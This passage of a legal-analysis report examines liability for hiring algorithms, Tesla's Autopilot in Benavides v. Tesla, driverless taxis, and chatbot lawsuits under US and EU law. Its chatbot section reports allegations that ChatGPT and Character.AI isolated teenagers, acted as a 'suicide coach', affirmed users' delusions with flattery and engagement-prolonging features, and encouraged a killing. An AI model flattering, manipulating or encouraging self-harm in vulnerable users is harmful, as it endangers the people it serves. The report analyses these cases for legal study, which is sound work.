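Publishing an audit can also be riskier than not publishing one. The audits report an *impact ratio*, one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 allows any ratio, but a plaintiff's lawyer can read the published figures. Of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall short. Several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The fine for failing to publish for a year is at most $547,500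 (365 days at $1,500 a day), and a discrimination case can cost far more.

Even a published audit can miss a disparity in who gets interviewed. For scoring tools, the law requires audits to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top ten scorers, and eight of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.25. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the audits for using metrics that do not reflect how employers use the tools, and for missing data on applicants' race and sex.

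### Whether reviewers catch errors

Employers' use of human reviewers to avoid audits would matter less if the reviewers reliably corrected the software. But reviewers may show *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on this with 528 online participants in the United States. Each participant had four minutes to read five résumés for a job and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with equally good work histories. The fifth was unqualified. Anyone who chose only qualified candidates therefore had to choose more from one racial group than the other.

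The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations, so they could set its bias exactly. The "moderate" levels came from the behaviour of real language models ranking résumés, or from the mirror image of that behaviour. These are the results for well-paid jobs such as construction manager and nurse practitioner:

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
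|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severely biased against them | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the AI's moderate bias almost exactly and reduced its severe bias by only about ten percentage points. For low-paid jobs, the reduction was 14 or 15 points. They showed no significant preference without AI or with neutral AI, so in this setting their bias came from the biased AI.

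The experiment is a harsh test in one respect, because the bias was visible only as a pattern over many shortlists and each participant saw just four shortlists. The four candidates on each were equally qualified, so a participant who followed the AI never chose a worse candidate, and no single shortlist looked wrong. At the moderate level of bias, a rough calculation suggests that someone would need more than 30 shortlists to tell a 74% rate from an even split with reasonable confidence. Most real recruiters would see that many shortlists but would not have the statistics needed to notice the pattern.

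This limits what the study shows about careless review, but it strengthens the objection to New York City's rule. The rule lets an employer skip the audit if recruiters give the score little enough weight, even though an audit across thousands of applications can find a pattern that a conscientious recruiter reading one file cannot.

Employers also may not know how much weight recruiters give the AI's advice. Participants who called it unimportant still changed their choices by an average of 49 percentage points when it severely favoured candidates against racial stereotypes, but by only 4 points when it favoured them in line with stereotypes. A recruiter could honestly but mistakenly report that work experience mattered more than the AI's score.

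Participants could also miss obvious errors. In 15% of trials (345 of 2,300), they chose the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended, and the researchers excluded those trials. Many professionals would presumably do better, but they get tired too. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters each assess 44 résumés with software of varying quality. Recruiters with better software put in less effort and judged applicants less accurately than those with worse software. If this holds generally, reviewers will pay the least attention once the software is good enough for employers to trust.

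### Review that does help

Other experiments suggest when a reviewer helps. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination tended to beat both when the people alone were better than the AI at the task. A recruiter who has run the warehouse and can phone a former employer may therefore improve on the software's score more than one who sees only the same résumé as the software.

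It also matters when people see the AI's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before they saw its suggestion, wait for it, or click to reveal it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations alone did. Participants liked them least, which may be one reason few products work this way.

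The evidence for training is weaker. In the hiring experiment, participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Wilson and colleagues also note that earlier studies disagree on whether people amplify an AI's bias or reduce it.

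None of the three tests that depend on a reviewer requires the employer to use these designs. California's comes closest, since a reviewer who must analyse other information could reasonably start with it. But employers buy the software to save time, and it saves almost none if a recruiter judges every application before seeing the score.

A quicker check would be to let the software reject 950 applicants and have a recruiter read a random 50 of those applications with the scores hidden. If the software had wrongly rejected 5% of the 950, the recruiter would have about a 92% chance of drawing at least one of them. A recruiter who recognised the mistake could have the cut-off changed for everyone. But the employer would gain no exemption under the rules in New York and California, and probably none under Article 22, because the other 900 rejections would still be fully automated. A competitor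 whose recruiters glance at every file and claim to give the score little weight has a better chance of being exempt from all three.

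## Tesla Autopilot and driverless cars: what a supervising human does to the maker's liability

A person supervising a car that steers itself may have only a few seconds to catch a mistake that can kill a stranger, whereas a recruiter reviewing a ranked list can go back to it the next day. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami decided in August 2025 that a driver who had looked away bore two thirds of the fault for such a death. The jury still ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, nearly twice its estimate of the victims' losses.

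### Who drives at each level

The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. Most legal disputes concern the three levels in the middle.

| Level | What the system does | What the person must do | Who counts as the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and correct the system at any moment | The person |
| 3 | Drives by itself in set conditions | Take over when the system asks | Depends on the country or state |
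| 4 | Drives by itself in set conditions, and stops safely if it cannot continue | Nothing | Usually the company that owns or runs the system |

Tesla's Autopilot is a level 2 system. It is agent-like because it steers the car without waiting for anyone's approval, but traffic law treats it as the driver's tool and holds the driver responsible for whatever the car does.

The level describes the role the maker gives the human, not how well the software drives. Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving can handle whole trips through a city, but it remains level 2 because Tesla tells drivers to supervise it. A carmaker can therefore improve its software for years without legally becoming the driver.

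### A dropped phone on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone during a call to American Airlines about a flight, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) states that Autopilot limits itself to 45 mph on such roads, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and doing 62 while the car kept steering. It also states that about a minute before the crash, the dashboard displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator.

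McGee bent down to look for the phone. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt. Anyone watching the road could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is 11 seconds at that speed. The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound a warning.

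McGee admitted that he had known before the crash that stopping at signs was his job. He also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. A driver can believe both, and one who does will probably watch the road less closely than one who believes only the first.

### Design and marketing

Benavides's family and Angulo argued that Tesla had made this kind of inattention likely. Tesla wrote in the owner's manual that Autopilot's steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee switch it on elsewhere. Federal crash investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had recommended in 2017 that carmakers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The plaintiffs said that Cadillac's Super Cruise already had this restriction, called *geofencing*.

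Their other main complaint was about how Tesla checked that drivers were paying attention. The car sensed whether the driver's hands were on the wheel. A driver who ignored enough warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. McGee got 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the final trip. Tesla recorded them and so had evidence that the human supervision its design relied on was nominal, but it did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

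A Tesla commercial that predated McGee's purchase stated that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, chief executive Elon Musk predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. There is no evidence that McGee saw the commercial, and he did not think Musk's claims had influenced his purchase. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. The same share of 100,000 drivers would be about 7,000 people.

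Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two of the four claims. She dismissed the manufacturing defect claim because there was no evidence that McGee's car departed from Tesla's design, rejecting the plaintiffs' suggestion that mistakes in AI software might count as manufacturing defects. She dismissed the negligent misrepresentation claim because Florida law requires the victims themselves to have relied on the false statement, and these victims were bystanders who had not relied on Tesla's statements.

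The claims of defective design and inadequate warnings went to the jury. Under Florida law, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative would have avoided the risk. Tesla argued that McGee was the only cause of the crash. Judge Bloom answered that an injury can have several legal causes if each was a substantial factor in causing it.

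### From $129 million to $243 million

The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the losses from Benavides's death at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). Tesla's bill follows from those figures:

- For Benavides's death: $59 million × 0.33 = $19.47 million
- For Angulo's injuries: $70 million × 0.33 = $23.10 million
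- Tesla's share of the compensation: $42.57 million
- With $200 million in punitive damages: $242.57 million

McGee's share was $86.43 million. He had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum, and Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, so Tesla doesn't have to cover what he could not pay. Unless his settlement was very large, the victims bear most of his share. If the jury had awarded only compensation, the driver's share of the fault would have saved Tesla two thirds of the loss.

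Punitive damages changed that result because they punish the defendant, and the jury did not reduce them by the driver's share of fault. Florida allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. For carmakers, its courts require a disregard for life comparable to that required for manslaughter. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida let the jury consider punitive damages because Tesla had refused to geofence Autopilot despite the NTSB's warning and evidence that it could do so.

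Tesla's total comes to 188% of the victims' losses. A company that expected to pay that much after every such crash would have a very strong reason to make drivers pay attention. But if Tesla paid 33% of the loss in every comparable case, juries would have to add a punitive award of the same relative size (155% of the loss) in about 43% of cases for Tesla to bear the full loss on average (0.67 ÷ 1.55).

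*Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (Marquette University Law School, 2025) recounts that in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. Benavides, which ended in the $242 million verdict, was the first of these cases in which the person killed was a bystander. Jurors may find it harder to clear a carmaker when the victim never chose to trust the car. Marquette warns that after this verdict, blaming the driver may no longer persuade juries.

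Tesla also seems to have learned that trials are risky. It turned down a $60 million settlement in Benavides before the $243 million verdict against it, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). In September 2026 it settled a suit over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a fire engine in California in 2023 with Autopilot on. The judge in that case had called the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading", according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). Defence lawyers at WSHB also warn carmakers that overpromising in marketing can expose them to punitive damages.

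### Tesla's appeal

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief for Tesla in July, lists the appeal as pending.

In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that no car in 2019 would have prevented this crash, because McGee was holding down the accelerator. It added that the plaintiffs' experts had not found any car that combined geofencing, a driver-facing camera, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. That may be true, but the plaintiffs needed only one reasonable change that would have prevented the crash, and Super Cruise already had the first two features.

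Causation is the harder problem for the plaintiffs. Geofencing would have switched Autopilot off on Card Sound Road, but it would not have physically stopped McGee from pressing the accelerator or handling his phone. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, conceded that he might have been distracted anyway. Her theory was that he felt free to reach for the phone because he thought the car would make up for his lapse. That is plausible and resembles what researchers have found when people review software's hiring advice, but nobody can prove that it explains what McGee did that evening.

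The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that Tesla might have reduced its liability by selling the Model S with no driver assistance at all, even though such features can prevent crashes. This is because the plaintiffs claimed that a car with Autopilot needed geofencing and a camera, but not that every car in 2019 did. The argument is a fair objection to a rule that punishes partial improvements. It is weaker when the missing safeguard is a cheap restriction on a feature the maker already sells, because the maker can add the restriction and keep the feature.

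Tesla later made a change of that kind when it recalled about two million cars in December 2023. Federal regulators had found that Autopilot did too little to alert inattentive drivers (Fortune, 2025). Cummings thought the new rules would probably have prevented the Key Largo crash, because McGee's strikeouts would have led to a suspension. Tesla still did not confine Autopilot to the roads it was designed for.

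Tesla's best argument is probably the one against punitive damages. In *Tesla v. Banner*, decided in February 2025, a Florida appeals court refused to allow such damages in a case over another Autopilot crash, partly because the system met industry standards and Tesla had warned drivers to stay alert. Federal courts applying Florida law normally follow the state's appeals courts, but Judge Bloom treated *Banner* as different because it concerned whether a plaintiff could add a punitive damages claim to a complaint. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) replies that this procedural difference matters little because the plaintiff in *Banner* had already finished gathering evidence.

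The size of the award is a separate dispute. Florida usually caps punitive damages at three times compensation. Judge Bloom calculated the cap from the full $129 million in compensation, while Tesla's supporters calculate it from Tesla's $42.57 million share. They also argue that when compensation is this large, the Constitution doesn't allow punitive damages to exceed it.

| Possible result on appeal | Compensation | Punitive damages | Tesla pays | As a share of the victims' loss |
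|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m | 188% |
| Cap based on Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m | 132% |
| One-to-one ratio | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m | 66% |
| No punitive damages | $42.57m | $0 | $42.57m | 33% |
| Tesla not liable | $0 | $0 | $0 | 0% |

If the court bases the cap on Tesla's share, carmakers in later cases will gain more from having a supervising driver who can share the fault. On these figures, each percentage point of fault shifted from Tesla to McGee would save Tesla $1.29 million in compensation and lower the cap by another $3.87 million. But the Chamber reasonably argues that under Judge Bloom's approach, a defendant only 1% at fault for a $1 million loss could owe $10,000 in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages.

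Tesla also has political support. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting the company, and that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make these systems died in committee in March 2026. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, also reports that the trial judge sanctioned the company in October 2025 over data from the crash. Tesla had denied to the plaintiffs that the data existed, but an outside researcher managed to retrieve them. Plaintiffs often need such data to show that a driver was not the only one at fault, and the carmaker usually controls it.

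### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in McGee's position to the part of a car that collapses in a collision to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame even if that person had little control over the system, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

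McGee fits the idea only in part, because he had a good deal of control. He was speeding with the accelerator down and had ignored dozens of warnings. A clearer example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 while its software was driving. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking in that mode, and its own software failed to identify Herzberg correctly as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

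Courts and investigators can also focus on whoever touched the controls last. In 2026 the NTSB found that a Tesla driver in Texas "overrode" Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator before the car hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The finding explains why the car did not slow down but leaves open why the driver pressed the pedal and whether a better design would have ignored that input.

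Comparative fault is less crude than the outcome of the Uber prosecution, since a jury can blame both the driver and the maker. But it still lowers what a maker owes when a driver makes a mistake that the maker's design encouraged. The EU's new product liability rules avoid part of this problem by barring makers from paying a victim less because a third party was also at fault.

### Mercedes takes responsibility in a traffic jam

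Mercedes-Benz tried the opposite arrangement with Drive Pilot, a level 3 system that it began selling in Germany in 2022 and later offered in Nevada and California. The car drove itself in slow motorway traffic, at up to 40 mph in the United States, in daylight and good weather. The person in the driver's seat could watch a film. If the system could not continue driving, it gave them ten seconds to take over and stopped the car if they didn't.

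Mercedes said it would accept responsibility if Drive Pilot caused a crash while the customer was using it as instructed, but it could still blame a customer who ignored a request to take over. German law lets people turn their attention away from the road while such a system is on, but it still classes whoever activated the system as the driver.

Even so, the promise gave Mercedes a reason to restrict the product, because Mercedes would have borne most of the risk if Drive Pilot failed on an unsuitable road. With Autopilot, most of that risk fell on the Tesla driver. Drive Pilot would not switch on outside its approved conditions, which is the geofencing that Tesla declined to add.

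Few people bought Drive Pilot. It cost American customers about $2,500 a year, and they could not use it on most trips. Mercedes left it out of the revised S-Class in January 2026, and the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* attributed the decision to low demand and high production costs. Mercedes shifted to a level 2 system that works in cities and leaves the driver responsible throughout. The company still hopes to offer a faster level 3 system by the end of the decade.

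### Taxis with nobody to blame

A level 4 taxi has no supervising driver to share the fault. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has carried the public in such cars in Phoenix since 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other American cities. The passenger has no duty to watch the road, so if the software causes a crash, Waymo can blame another road user or a supplier, but not its customer.

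States have had to decide whom to treat as the driver of a driverless car. Under Texas traffic law, the owner of the automated system counts as the operator. In 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but had nobody to ticket. Since July 2026, state law has let officers send a notice of the violation to the company instead.

There is some evidence that driverless cars are safer than human drivers. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared injury and property damage claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with the number expected from human drivers in the same areas. Waymo had two injury claims, compared with an expected 26, and nine property damage claims, compared with an expected 78. Waymo helped to write the study and chooses where its cars operate, so the results may overstate their safety, but the gap is very large. The design that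 leaves the company with the most liability therefore appears to be the safest one on the road. This does not show that liability made it safe, because a company would be foolish to remove the driver before its software was good.

Cruise, owned by General Motors, shows how quickly a company can fail without a driver to share the blame. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, and fled. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not told regulators about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

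### Britain's rule for the person in the seat

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility in advance for how a self-driving car drives to a company, usually the maker or the software developer. The act calls this company the "authorised self-driving entity". The government will authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. Regulators can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation, and the company commits a crime if it withholds safety information from them or gives them false safety information.

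The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". Prosecutors cannot charge that person with an offence such as dangerous driving for what the car does while it drives itself. The protection ends if the car asks the user to take over and the user fails to do so in time. Users remain responsible for things like insurance and seat belts. The government expects the full system to begin in the second half of 2027.

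Compensation follows an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the maker. The victim doesn't need to prove a defect or wait for the companies to resolve their dispute. The insurer takes on the difficult product liability case, and it has more money and expertise than an injured pedestrian.

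Neither law would have changed McGee's position, since Autopilot needs supervision and would not qualify as self-driving. But British drivers must carry unlimited cover for injuries to other people, so in Britain his insurer would have had to compensate Benavides's family and Angulo in full, though British courts award far smaller sums. Florida does not require most drivers to carry insurance for injuring others, so victims there have more reason to sue the carmaker and stand to lose more when a jury puts most of the fault on the driver.

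The British threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it, because a maker that tells drivers to supervise avoids the duties of an authorised entity, however well its software drives. The act reduces this incentive by making it an offence to market a car in a way that could mislead people into thinking it drives itself. California's motor-vehicle regulator found in December 2025 that Tesla's names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misled buyers, and the company stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there early in 2026.

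### Has liability kept carmakers at level 2?

Keeping the driver responsible saves a carmaker money, and the amount depends on how widely people use the system. Suppose that crashes cost an average of 5 cents per mile driven (an invented figure). A Drive Pilot customer who uses the system for 1,000 miles a year in traffic jams would then cost Mercedes $50 a year in claims, which is small compared with a $2,500 subscription. A customer who uses a system for 10,000 miles a year on all kinds of roads would cost its maker $500, and two million such customers would cost it $1 billion a year.

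The sum suggests that liability did not end Drive Pilot. Mercedes had accepted responsibility where it cost little to do so, but it lacked customers willing to pay for expensive sensors and backup systems that they could seldom use. Legal uncertainty is also a weak explanation, because Germany had had legislation on such cars since 2017.

Technical limits explain much of the rest. At 70 mph, a car covers more than 1,000 feet in the ten seconds that a level 3 system gives the driver to take over. The software has to drive safely for that whole distance, even if it has just encountered something it cannot interpret. After its own employees stopped paying attention during tests, Google gave up on a system that needed occasional human help, and Waymo later removed the driver altogether. Waymo can also spread the cost of its sensors over many paid trips a day, unlike a private owner.

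Liability better explains how companies have sold level 2. Tesla could offer Autopilot on almost any road, with weak checks on the driver, partly because the driver would bear most of the blame when it failed. If Tesla had owed the full loss from every crash on roads that its own manual ruled out, geofencing would have looked much cheaper by comparison. But Cadillac chose tighter limits under the same American law, so liability did not force Tesla's decision.

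Tesla gives up this advantage when it runs taxis. In June 2025 it began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat to monitor the car. If such an employee misses a hazard, Tesla must pay for the employee's share of the fault, through vicarious liability, as well as its own.

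## Chatbots as products: the Character.AI case and Europe's new product liability law

A car is plainly a product, so the jury in *Benavides* could go straight to whether Tesla had designed it badly. Families who blame a chatbot for a death must first persuade an American court that the chatbot is a product. Its maker can argue that it provides a service, or that the chatbot's answers are speech. A new European Union directive classes software as a product and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

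### Why the label matters

Strict liability can apply to products, but someone harmed by a service generally has to prove negligence. If the harm comes from speech, the First Amendment to the US Constitution may defeat the claim. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE, reports the chatbot maker's argument that the amendment has barred similar suits against other media for decades.

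SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* traces strict liability to Roger Traynor, a California Supreme Court justice who argued in the 1940s that manufacturers can anticipate dangers that buyers cannot, and can insure against them. Under the Third Restatement, a product is tangible property, but courts may also treat electricity or software as a product if people acquire and use it much as they do tangible property. Services are not products, because a provider usually tailors them to one customer. A chatbot doesn't fit neatly into either category, since millions of people use the same model but each has a different conversation with it.

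California's courts have disagreed, for similar reasons, about whether social media platforms are products. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the judge dismissed the product claims because platforms are intangible and everyone uses them differently. In *Neville v. Snap*, another judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let such claims continue. A federal court considered whether individual features, rather than whole platforms, could be products.

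The plaintiff in *K.G.M.* still won in March 2026, when the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. A verdict like this surely gives these companies some incentive to make their products less addictive, although SCOCAblog argues that they would have none without strict liability. In the many states that use the risk-utility test for design defects, a product claim is also close to a negligence claim. A chatbot company therefore gains less from calling its product a service than from calling its output speech.

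The speech defence is most useful to makers of tool-like systems, such as chatbots that only produce text. A company whose software sends a customer's savings to the wrong account can hardly argue that the transfer was speech. It is less clear whether the service label favours tool-like or agent-like designs. Gabison and Xian consider AI agents more like services as they become more autonomous, while SCOCAblog calls the removal of human judgment the hallmark of a product and gives driverless cars as an example. SCOCAblog's view seems more convincing for mass-market agents, because a company that uses one model to book flights for a million people isn't tailoring its work the way a travel agent does.

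### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell, died by suicide. Users of the Character.AI app talk with invented characters, and Sewell had allegedly fallen in love with one based on *Game of Thrones*. Character Technologies argued, among other things, that strict liability could not apply because its chatbot is software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

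Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in central Florida let most of the claims proceed on 21 May 2025. She treated Character.AI as a product so far as the claims arose from "defects in the Character A.I. app", such as its failure to verify users' ages, but not from "ideas or expressions within the app". She also declined to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech, so the companies could have raised that argument again later. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported that she dismissed a claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

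The internet-law scholar Eric Goldman considers the ruling extremely dangerous for the AI industry. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that there is no real line between an app's defects and its expression, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. He adds that a missing age check cannot be a defect if the First Amendment prevents the government from requiring one. That argument has been weaker since June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites.

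Goldman's first argument is stronger for some features than for others. A court can evaluate an age check or a time limit without reading any conversations. Flattery is much harder to separate from expression because it consists entirely of words. But testers could send a model thousands of prompts and count how often it agrees with a user's delusion. A claim based on that rate would concern how the company trained the model, and a jury would not have to decide whether any particular sentence was acceptable. Whether the First Amendment allows such a claim is still unsettled.

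Judge Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component, based on allegations that Google first built the underlying model and helped integrate it into the app. Goldman worries that this could make any company that supplies a language model strictly liable for what other businesses build with it. Such companies might then offer only their own products. Fewer developers would be able to experiment with chatbots and agents, but the company that knows the model best would control the design of the finished product.

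The parties settled before trial. No appeals court reviewed Judge Conway's reasoning, and other courts are free to reject it.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his loved ones and became his suicide coach, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). According to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, OpenAI says that Adam had thought about suicide for years, consulted other sources, and misled ChatGPT by pretending that his questions were about a fictional character. The company also says ChatGPT advised him more than a hundred times to contact crisis services.

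If that figure is right, both sides can use it. OpenAI can present the referrals as repeated warnings that Adam ignored. His parents can reply that ChatGPT detected signs of danger a hundred times and still kept the conversation going, much as Tesla's system recorded McGee's 23 strikeouts and let him keep using Autopilot.

The case is still at an early stage. On 3 February, the Superior Court of California's *Order re* (2026) coordinated it with eleven other suits against OpenAI, over Matthew Raine's opposition, and paused them all until a judge took over the group. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported in August that Judge Ethan Schulman had approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers. He has not yet issued any reported ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product.

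A federal court may decide that question first. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes a claim that ChatGPT encouraged Stein-Erik Soelberg to kill his mother and then himself. His estate and his mother's have both sued. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the suit by Soelberg's estate because of the parallel case in state court. Courthouse News reports that Seeborg let the suit proceed and accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law.

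A company can mislead customers about either a product or a service, so state attorneys general can sue over false safety claims without settling whether a chatbot is a product. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The same day, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four more private suits, which the group expects to join the coordinated cases.

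### Engaging features in a tool-like system

In their petition for coordination, the families' lawyers blamed several features of ChatGPT: a persistent memory that stores intimate details, a human-like manner that suggests empathy, and a tendency to affirm the user's emotions. They also objected that it pushes users to continue conversations and is available at all hours. Garcia (2025) made a similar complaint to the US Senate, describing a chatbot memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

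None of these features makes a system agent-like. A chatbot with a warm personality and a long memory still only produces text, and a person takes any action that follows. Prolonging conversations comes closest, because software that ends every reply with a new question takes some initiative, but the user still decides whether to answer. Memory is useful in both designs, because an agent needs it to finish a long task and a chatbot can use it to avoid asking the same question twice.

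These features can weaken the human check that a tool-like design relies on. A lawyer can compare a draft with the statute, but a teenager who has confided in a chatbot for months may trust it more than the people who could correct it. Requiring confirmation is the obvious safeguard for an agent that spends money, but it would do nothing here because the user already takes the last step. Better safeguards would be age checks, a memory that doesn't treat signs of distress as user preferences, or a rule that ends risky conversations and offers a human contact.

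Liability for these features therefore gives companies a reason to make chatbots less absorbing, but little reason to favour either tools or agents. It does, however, reduce the legal advantage of offering a chatbot that only gives advice. OpenAI's defence in the Nippon Life lawsuit, that ChatGPT is a tool, would not defeat a claim that the tool is defective.

### What Europe's directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for defective software whether or not the injured person paid for it. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the directive's introductory text treats AI developers as manufacturers. Because the directive covers all software, a developer cannot avoid it by building AI that gives advice instead of acting.

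A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users, and any ability the product has to keep learning after it reaches the market. That last factor might apply to a chatbot whose memory gradually changes how it treats a lonely user. A maker can't defend itself just by showing that the chatbot behaved well when it was released.

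The maker also remains responsible for software defects that arise later, as long as it controls the product, and being able to supply updates counts as control. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can do this for as long as the service exists. It can be liable for an update that makes the chatbot dangerous and for failing to issue one needed for safety. A later improvement does not by itself prove that the older version was defective, so companies have less reason to fear that fixing a problem will be used against them, as it was against Aesthetify in Hamm.

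Makers have a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This could matter for AI, because developers often discover what a model does only after many people have used it. But for software that remains under the maker's control, knowledge gained after release also counts. A developer that learns in March that its model encourages delusions would have trouble using the defence for an injury in June. Countries may also restrict the defence, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

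The directive lets individuals claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, as well as for financial losses that follow from such damage, such as wages lost after an injury. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data with any professional use. It also doesn't cover money that an AI agent spent by mistake. Heyneman would therefore have had no claim under the directive for the Davos sponsorship, and a business whose agent paid a forged invoice would have none either. The directive could apply if a personal agent deleted someone's family photographs.

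The law exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, which covers a volunteer who publishes a small model, but a company that gives a model away as part of its business can be liable. A business that builds a volunteer's model into its own product is responsible if the model makes that product defective. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market or into service also counts as a manufacturer. A deployer that retrains a chatbot could therefore take on a developer's liability.

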